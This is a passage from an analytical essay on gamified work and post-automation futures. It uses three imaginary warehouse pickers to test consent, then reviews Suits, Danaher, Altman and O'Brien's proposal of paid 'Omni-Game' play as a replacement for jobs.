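Defenders of gamification can say that many people pass both checks and still want the game. Someone learning Spanish may know that a streak plays on her fear of loss and be grateful for it. In one of the writing experiments, people with calculated points reported the most freedom of choice, though few answered the survey.

At work, it is harder to tell whether people really endorse a game, because a new employee may agree to it just to please her manager. Nguyen compares consent to value capture with clicking "agree" on a software licence. The user of a step counter must accept or reject the whole package, and has no say in how it counts steps. Consent would mean more if the employer asked again every few months and let staff change parts of the scoring.

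Another defence is that workers in tedious jobs have little autonomy to lose. A picker who takes whatever item a light points to makes few decisions, and she may have no rich values about her work that a cartoon car race could replace. Nguyen's definition of value capture supports this, since it applies only to people who already have such values. This is a good reply for very dull tasks, but it overlooks the other things the picker values during a shift, such as her lunch, a healthy back and her friendships with colleagues, which a race can push aside.

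The New Republic's review of Hon's book links this dullness to Taylorism, under which employers deliberately kept the purpose of the work obscure to workers and reduced their training, in order to pay them less and get more out of them. Hon sees much workplace gamification as the same project with better tools. Stockholm University's *Video games at work?*, an article by researchers in the field, calls gamification a sticking plaster that makes work feel more meaningful "without it actually becoming so". If a game makes dull work bearable, the firm has less reason to give workers more say over it. That could be a loss for workers, but only in firms that would otherwise have redesigned the work, and there may be few of those. In *Redemption Through Play?*, Butler and Spoelstra argue that many critics are misguided in believing that a purer kind of play, pursued for its own sake, could make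 work meaningful.

The defence of gamified work that takes agency most seriously is that games teach skill and self-command. Nguyen says he gets bored within a minute if he just sits by a river, but that fly fishing lets him concentrate for hours. A work game might help a restless bookkeeper concentrate in the same way, and the ability would be hers if she could use it without the game. This suggests judging work games by what workers can do after the game ends. By that standard, KPMG's training game probably did more for people than the points for drinking water.

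### Three pickers and the test of terms

Three imaginary pickers work in different warehouses with the same shelves, wage and required rate. Comparing them can show how far the right to leave a game helps a job pass the test of terms.

Dana's screen shows a cartoon car that moves when she picks an item, and she can switch it off. Erik has the same car but can't switch it off, and his manager looks at the race results before his review. Farah sees no car, but her employer secretly ranks the pickers, gives the leaders the best routes, and gives her a run of easy items whenever she slows down, so that she feels she is doing well and speeds up.

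| | Dana | Erik | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to enter the game? | Yes | No, it came with the job | No, she has never heard of it |
| Can leave it? | Yes, with a switch | Only by leaving the job | Only by leaving the job, without knowing what she left |
| Cost of losing | None, if nobody keeps the score | A worse review | Worse routes, and so a lower rate |
| Can judge whether it is fair? | Yes | Yes, but objecting may not help | No |

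Dana's game passes the test as long as using the switch doesn't put her at a disadvantage. A promise from the employer is not enough, because colleagues who play may speed up and leave her among the slowest. The employer would have to leave the standard unchanged and prevent managers from seeing who plays.

The switch also does not protect against value capture. Dana likes the car, so she is the most likely of the three to start caring about it too much, and the switch helps only if she still wants to use it. Board games have an advantage here because they end, and people can then notice whether they enjoyed themselves. An employer could copy this by running the race for two weeks, stopping it, and restarting it only for pickers who ask. The race would lose some players, mostly those who did not miss it.

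Erik's game fails the test completely and is what Hon calls coercive gamification. But Erik understands his situation. He can complain, join a union or cheat. He can also keep what 99% Invisible calls "ironic distance", chasing the points for the sake of his review without believing they matter. His values may well be safer than Dana's, though he has much less freedom.

On Suits's account, Farah is not playing a game, because she cannot accept rules she doesn't know about. Reiland's version lets somebody else put the rules in force, but it is still hard to call her a player when she isn't trying to win. The easy items may make her shift more pleasant than Erik's. If only the worker's experience mattered, the hidden design could be the best of the three, and the employer would have a reason never to tell her. But she has no chance to decide whether she minds the design, so she cannot consent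 or object to it. If she wonders why her routes are getting worse, she will probably blame herself.

Her employer could put her in Erik's position by telling her about the ranking, and Erik's employer could put him in Dana's position by adding a switch that is safe to use. Neither change would cost much. But Dana still has to meet the required rate and pay her rent, so although she can leave the race, she has to keep picking.

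## If machines do the productive work, could paid games take the place of jobs?

Automation could free Dana from picking. It might make goods so cheap that nobody has to earn a living, or it might end her job and leave her needing another income. Several writers think people in such a world would spend much of their time on games, and one has proposed paying people to play.

### The tasks AI reaches first

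*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that AI may take the interesting parts of work and leave people the dull ones, the opposite of what people often expect. In the study, 202 American workers, recruited online, rated 171 tasks from 22 occupations on 33 questions, such as whether a task called for new ideas or made them happy. OpenAI's GPT-4o then answered the same questions for 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations. The researchers used an index built from AI patents to identify tasks that AI could plausibly do or greatly speed up. They compared 3,179 of these exposed tasks with 2,349 less exposed ones, all done mainly on computers.

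The exposed tasks, such as an art director's first layouts and an actuary's probability tables for natural disasters, scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work. The less exposed tasks, such as counselling a student, scored higher for emotional awareness, meeting in person, building relationships and social connection. The 197 developers surveyed favoured politeness in AI tools, while the workers wanted straightforward answers.

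The differences between the two groups of tasks are small. The researchers counted a gap of 0.1 points or more on a five-point scale as meaningful, but two people rating the same task typically differed by about a full point. With only the human ratings, the results for happiness and freedom held up but the creativity result did not, so it may reflect how GPT-4o rates creativity. Patents also show what inventors hope to automate, which may differ from what employers do automate.

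Even a weak pattern matters for gamification, though. If the art director stops sketching layouts and only corrects a machine's, the firm has a duller job to make appealing with points. Ranjit and colleagues fear "mass demoralization" more than mass unemployment. They suggest letting workers mark the stages they want to do themselves, and having the software comment on those stages without doing them.

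### A farmer's view of office work

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects people to find new jobs, even if the jobs look silly. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would say many people today have "fake jobs" and are only playing games to entertain themselves. He hoped that jobs a thousand years from now would look "very fake" too, and had no doubt they would feel important to the people doing them. eWeek's *Sam Altman* reports a later version, in which people today might call their own jobs "a lot more real than this game you're playing to entertain yourself".

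The farmer is applying something like the test of activity, and office work passes it because he can't see what the work is for. A widow waiting for her insurer to pay for flood repairs could tell him what a claims handler does. The handler also knows she isn't playing, because she could lose her own home if she stopped working.

John Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, gives much the same answer to the claim that work is already a game because so many jobs are pointless. He argues that the tasks may be pointless but having the job is not, because people without one may end up destitute and looked down on. Altman's future jobs would therefore be games only if people could live without them, and he doesn't say whether they could.

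### Suits's Utopia

Suits imagined a future with no need for jobs. His book *The Grasshopper* (1978) reverses Aesop's fable, making the idle Grasshopper wise and the hard-working ants mistaken. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes the main argument. A prudent person gives up something good, such as leisure, only to get something better, such as survival, and makes as few of these sacrifices as possible. On this view, work aims at a state in which nobody has to work. The Grasshopper's only argument against living his way is that, at present, people who don't work die.

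Paid games would not take the place of jobs in Suits's Utopia. According to Yorke (2018), in *Bernard Suits on Capacities*, computers controlled by thought meet every need and want there at once. A Utopian can have a house just by thinking of it. If she lays the bricks herself, she has chosen a slower way because she wants to build, and on Suits's definition she is playing a game. Scientific research in Utopia is a game for the same reason. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Danaher calls such activities games by default, as opposed to games by design, such as chess.

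Suits's argument shows that anything difficult a Utopian did would be a game, but it doesn't show that only games would be worth doing. Talking to a friend isn't a game, and Utopians could still enjoy it. Suits also worried that they would be bored, and urged people to start designing better games now. Yorke reads this as a hope that new games will bring out abilities that ordinary life never uses, much as nobody had a use for pedalling before somebody invented the pedal.

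In another paper, Yorke objected that nobody can say what the Utopian games would be. Suits's Utopia has no harm, wrongdoing or boredom, which seems to rule out boxing, Diplomacy (because players lie), noughts and crosses (because players can solve it), and perhaps even chess, since Utopians would have unlimited time to study it. Danaher thinks this is too strict, because perfect medicine could repair a boxer's injuries, bluffing in Diplomacy is not really lying, and people who tire of one game can take up another. Chess supports him, since millions of people still play it even though computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. People can keep playing a game that machines play better, so games look like a safe alternative for people whose jobs are automated.

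### Danaher's case for a life of games

Danaher thinks people should welcome such a retreat long before computers can give them everything they want. He accepts that many workers are happy. But he argues that although it makes sense for each person to take a job and stay employable, most people end up with less freedom, security and time when everybody does so. He expects technology to make this worse, partly through surveillance.

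He also worries that machines capable enough to abolish unpleasant jobs would take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which give many people's lives meaning. He had earlier suggested that people could keep up by merging more closely with machines, but he came to think that this might not work, or that it might work and draw people back into jobs. He now proposes that people leave such goals to the machines and spend their lives on family, friends and games. He adds to Suits's definition that a game must be trivial, meaning that winning serves no larger purpose, though the skills, friendships and frustrations it produces can still be real. Foldit would probably fail this condition, because its players are trying to help biologists.

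His first argument is that people could practise a craft properly if they didn't need to make money. A master furniture maker or chess player lives well by getting very good at something for its own sake, but that need pushes the furniture maker towards quick, mediocre work. Nobody needs a hand-forged sword any more, and Danaher thinks pay is the only thing that stops a modern blacksmith's work from being a game.

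Danaher's second argument draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who ranked human activity in three levels: labour, which keeps people alive; work, which makes lasting things; and action, which is doing something new among other people. She thought modern technology had reduced nearly everything to labour. Danaher argues that games would bring action back, since players invent moves in front of their peers and would have more time for politics. He puts little weight on this argument, and politics fits it badly because political decisions are not trivial.

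Third, he defends idleness. He notes that people in basic-income experiments did not become idle, although he admits that nobody can yet run the experiment in a world without work. He also borrows the philosopher Brian O'Connor's idea that an idle life can be freer than a busy one. Somebody who doesn't depend on employers or customers can choose how to live, and is harder to manipulate through the need for money or status.

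The argument from idleness supports a right not to work more than it supports paid games, since an idle person may not want to play. The argument from craft is the most persuasive, because Deci's experiments also suggest that payment can spoil an activity people enjoy. But it implies that paying people to play would spoil the games too.

### Whether achievement needs a purpose

Danaher's critics doubt that success at trivial goals is enough for a good life. In *Work, Play, Reality*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) define achievement as using one's powers to meet a difficult challenge for a worthwhile end. Getting a ball into a hole is not a very worthwhile end, so they conclude that for most people golf or chess cannot replace the achievement of a nurse or a plumber. They point out that people in well-paid but pointless jobs often feel unfulfilled, even when the tasks are hard. They add that when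 factory workers play football in their lunch break, the main value is probably fun.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks that games offer achievement because overcoming difficulty is good in itself. But in a passage quoted by IEET, a technology think tank, he ranks athletic success below equally hard success that "produce[s] a great good". Danaher replies that people may have to leave the pursuit of these goods to machines when machines do it better. If self-driving cars are safer, for example, someone who insists on driving puts others at risk for the sake of her own sense of purpose.

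Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, would agree about the cars. In his example, a researcher who has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer should immediately accept a finished cure from an alien, because the patients matter more than the satisfaction of finding it. But he argues that a goal people can complete cannot give life meaning forever. People also need activities that are good to pursue, that take effort and their own skill, and that they could lose at. If software kept making games easier, eventually a game would only show a victory screen, and the player would have nothing to do. By his standard, the run of easy items that Farah's employer gives her would ruin any game she thought she was playing, because somebody else has decided that she will do well.

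So the critics' objection is stronger when there is more left for people to do. It has little force in Suits's Utopia, where nobody is ill, but a lot while hospitals are short of nurses. Ranjit and colleagues' results suggest that caring for people is among the kinds of work AI will be able to do later.

### Games that pay a living

Unlike Utopians, people who lose their jobs before Utopia arrives will need money. In *The Omni-Game Economy*, James O'Brien (2026), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes paying them to play games. He assumes that machines will come to do nearly every task better and more cheaply than people. Output would then rise while most people were out of work, and the problem would be how to share that output.

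The Omni-Game would be a huge catalogue of activities that all pay in one currency, which players could exchange for ordinary money without fees. They could slay dragons, solve puzzles, play sports matches, walk nature trails or gamble in casinos with the odds tilted in their favour. A few games already let people earn money. Entropia Universe, an online world, exchanges ten of its dollars for one US dollar. But O'Brien notes that in nearly all such games most players lose, and their losses keep the game running. The Omni-Game would instead pay out more than it took in.

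He sets three requirements. A full-time player must earn enough to live reasonably. Higher earnings should take more time, effort, skill or luck. And the games must offer challenge, growth and safe competition, or people will get bored and look for destructive outlets.

O'Brien calls these activities games rather than jobs because nobody would gain by automating them. A builder loses work if a robot can build a house more cheaply, but a company gains nothing by having its own bots slay dragons on its own servers. This definition is broader than Suits's because it includes a stroll along a trail, which has no obstacles to overcome. But it excludes some things most people would call games, such as professional football, which counts as work because people pay to watch and AI performers may one day compete for the same audience.

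O'Brien's reasoning overlooks the players' incentives. The company gains nothing from bots, but a player would. If the game pays $15 an hour and an AI agent that can play it costs $1 an hour to run, anyone could make $14 an hour while asleep. O'Brien says that keeping bots out would be a top priority, but the company would have to check constantly that a person was playing. That could mean cameras and timed responses, much like the monitoring in a warehouse. Bots would be easier to keep out of sports matches, but keeping them out would be practically impossible under his idea of paying people by the number of posts they view.

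### Who would pay, and what they would get

O'Brien wants private companies to fund the Omni-Game because he doubts that governments can design and sustain large-scale redistribution. Firms that own robots, farms and factories would pay people to play, then sell them goods for the game money. He concedes that this looks strange from a capitalist perspective.

It also gives each firm a reason to let other firms pay the players. Suppose a company pays a million players $30,000 a year, or $30 billion. If they spend it all on the company's own goods, which its robots make for $3 billion, the scheme costs the company $3 billion. If they spend it all with a rival, the company loses the full $30 billion and the rival gets the sales. Every firm wants its customers to have money but would rather another firm provided it. A tax solves this problem by making all firms contribute.

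O'Brien suggests two motives that could overcome it. One is that rich people like gratitude, and they already pay for museums and hospitals. The other, more cynical motive is power: "if you control the Omni-Game, then you control the players." He hopes that several Omni-Games would compete and that players could move between them. He also thinks that an owner who doesn't need people to produce anything would have less reason than an employer to mistreat them.

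That last point has some force, since nobody would need to push players to pick faster. But an employer's need for workers also protects them. Burawoy's machinists could hold back output, and a firm whose staff strike loses money. If Omni-Game players went on strike, the operator would save the money it paid them. Their only leverage would be the prestige and political influence the operator got from having them, which it might value less after an election. A player who lost her account could also lose her entire income, as a ride-hailing driver can, but she would have no ordinary job to go back to. Depending on such a company would be worse than depending on an employer, unless players had real alternatives.

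### Wanting to be useful

O'Brien writes, without naming a source, that perhaps as many as 85% of people dislike their jobs. Clara Collier's *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other* cites Pew surveys in which about 85% of Americans are somewhat or completely satisfied with theirs. But people can be satisfied with a job and still prefer not to need it.

She also describes what people missed when the pandemic closed their workplaces. A Las Vegas bartender didn't want "free money for no work" and said that people want to feel useful. An analysis of thousands of life stories that American writers collected in the late 1930s found that work mattered as much as family and community. People usually valued pride in doing a job well, their skills, and the recognition of bosses and colleagues.

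Collier thinks people need the respect of their peers, and that work lets them earn it for what they do rather than for who they know. She does not conclude that they need jobs. Many people expect relationships to take the place of work when machines do everything else, and she fears they are right. Her examples are societies where status did not come from work. Courtiers at Versailles were obsessed with rank and gossip. Wealthy women in a Midwestern city in the 1980s raised money for charities, and one admitted that "it's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying". In Boston's West End in the 1950s, working-class Italian Americans had warm, close-knit circles of relatives and friends, but they bullied boys who did too well at school and distrusted leaders too much to organise effectively against the demolition of their neighbourhood.

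These societies differed in many other ways, and Collier admits that the courtiers' behaviour was not the inevitable result of a life without work. But if she is right about respect, games might serve people better than relationships alone, because a chess rating depends on results rather than on who the player's friends are. A five-a-side team also needs its goalkeeper to turn up, even though the match itself is unnecessary. Versailles is a warning here too, since courtiers attended its many plays and games mainly to see who else was there.

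A job's usefulness to other people is harder for a game to copy. O'Brien rules out digging holes and filling them in again, because pointless work is not rewarding, and pretending it was necessary would create a reason to give it to a machine. His games therefore have to be openly useless. They could give the bartender an income and rivals, but not customers who want a drink.

### What a guaranteed income would change

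On its own, the Omni-Game fails the test of terms for anyone with no other income. Its second requirement makes this worse, because if earnings depend on skill and luck, some full-time players will have months when they can't pay the rent.

| | Do people have to play to live? | Who can stop the money? |
|---|---|---|
| Suits's Utopia | No | Nobody needs any, but everything depends on the computers |
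| Danaher's life of games, with a basic income | No | The government, by changing the law |
| The Omni-Game alone | Yes, unless they can find other work | The operator |
| The Omni-Game with a basic income | No | The operator can stop only the winnings |

Guaranteeing players a minimum income need not cost more. Suppose an operator has $2.5 million a month to pay 1,000 players. If pay depends entirely on results, players average $2,500, but an unlucky one might get $900. The operator could instead pay everyone $2,000 and distribute the remaining $500 per player as winnings. The Chicago machinists worked hard under a similar arrangement.

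An Omni-Game operator could pay people whether or not they slew dragons and lose nothing, because killing dragons in a game produces nothing it needs. The usual worry about an unconditional income, that people will stop producing things, applies instead to workplaces such as a warehouse, which would soon stop sending out orders if it paid pickers whether or not they picked. The remaining reason to make people play for their rent is that it would be good for them. But many people will play without that pressure if the games are as good as O'Brien hopes, and otherwise the players have a job they would rather leave. With a guaranteed income, people could still choose real stakes, for instance by climbing mountains or betting their winnings at poker.

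O'Brien does not object to combining his scheme with a tax-funded income, but Ober and Tasioulas doubt that such an income would last. Mass unemployment, they argue, would create inequalities of status and erode people's skills, and so weaken the democratic spirit that sustains the income. Even if it lasted, it would not restore the achievement, friendship and self-esteem that they think people get from work. Recipients would depend on a single payer, as Omni-Game players would, but they could vote against a government that cut their income, and perhaps sue it, while a player who fell out with an Omni-Game's operator could only move to another game, if one existed and would accept her.
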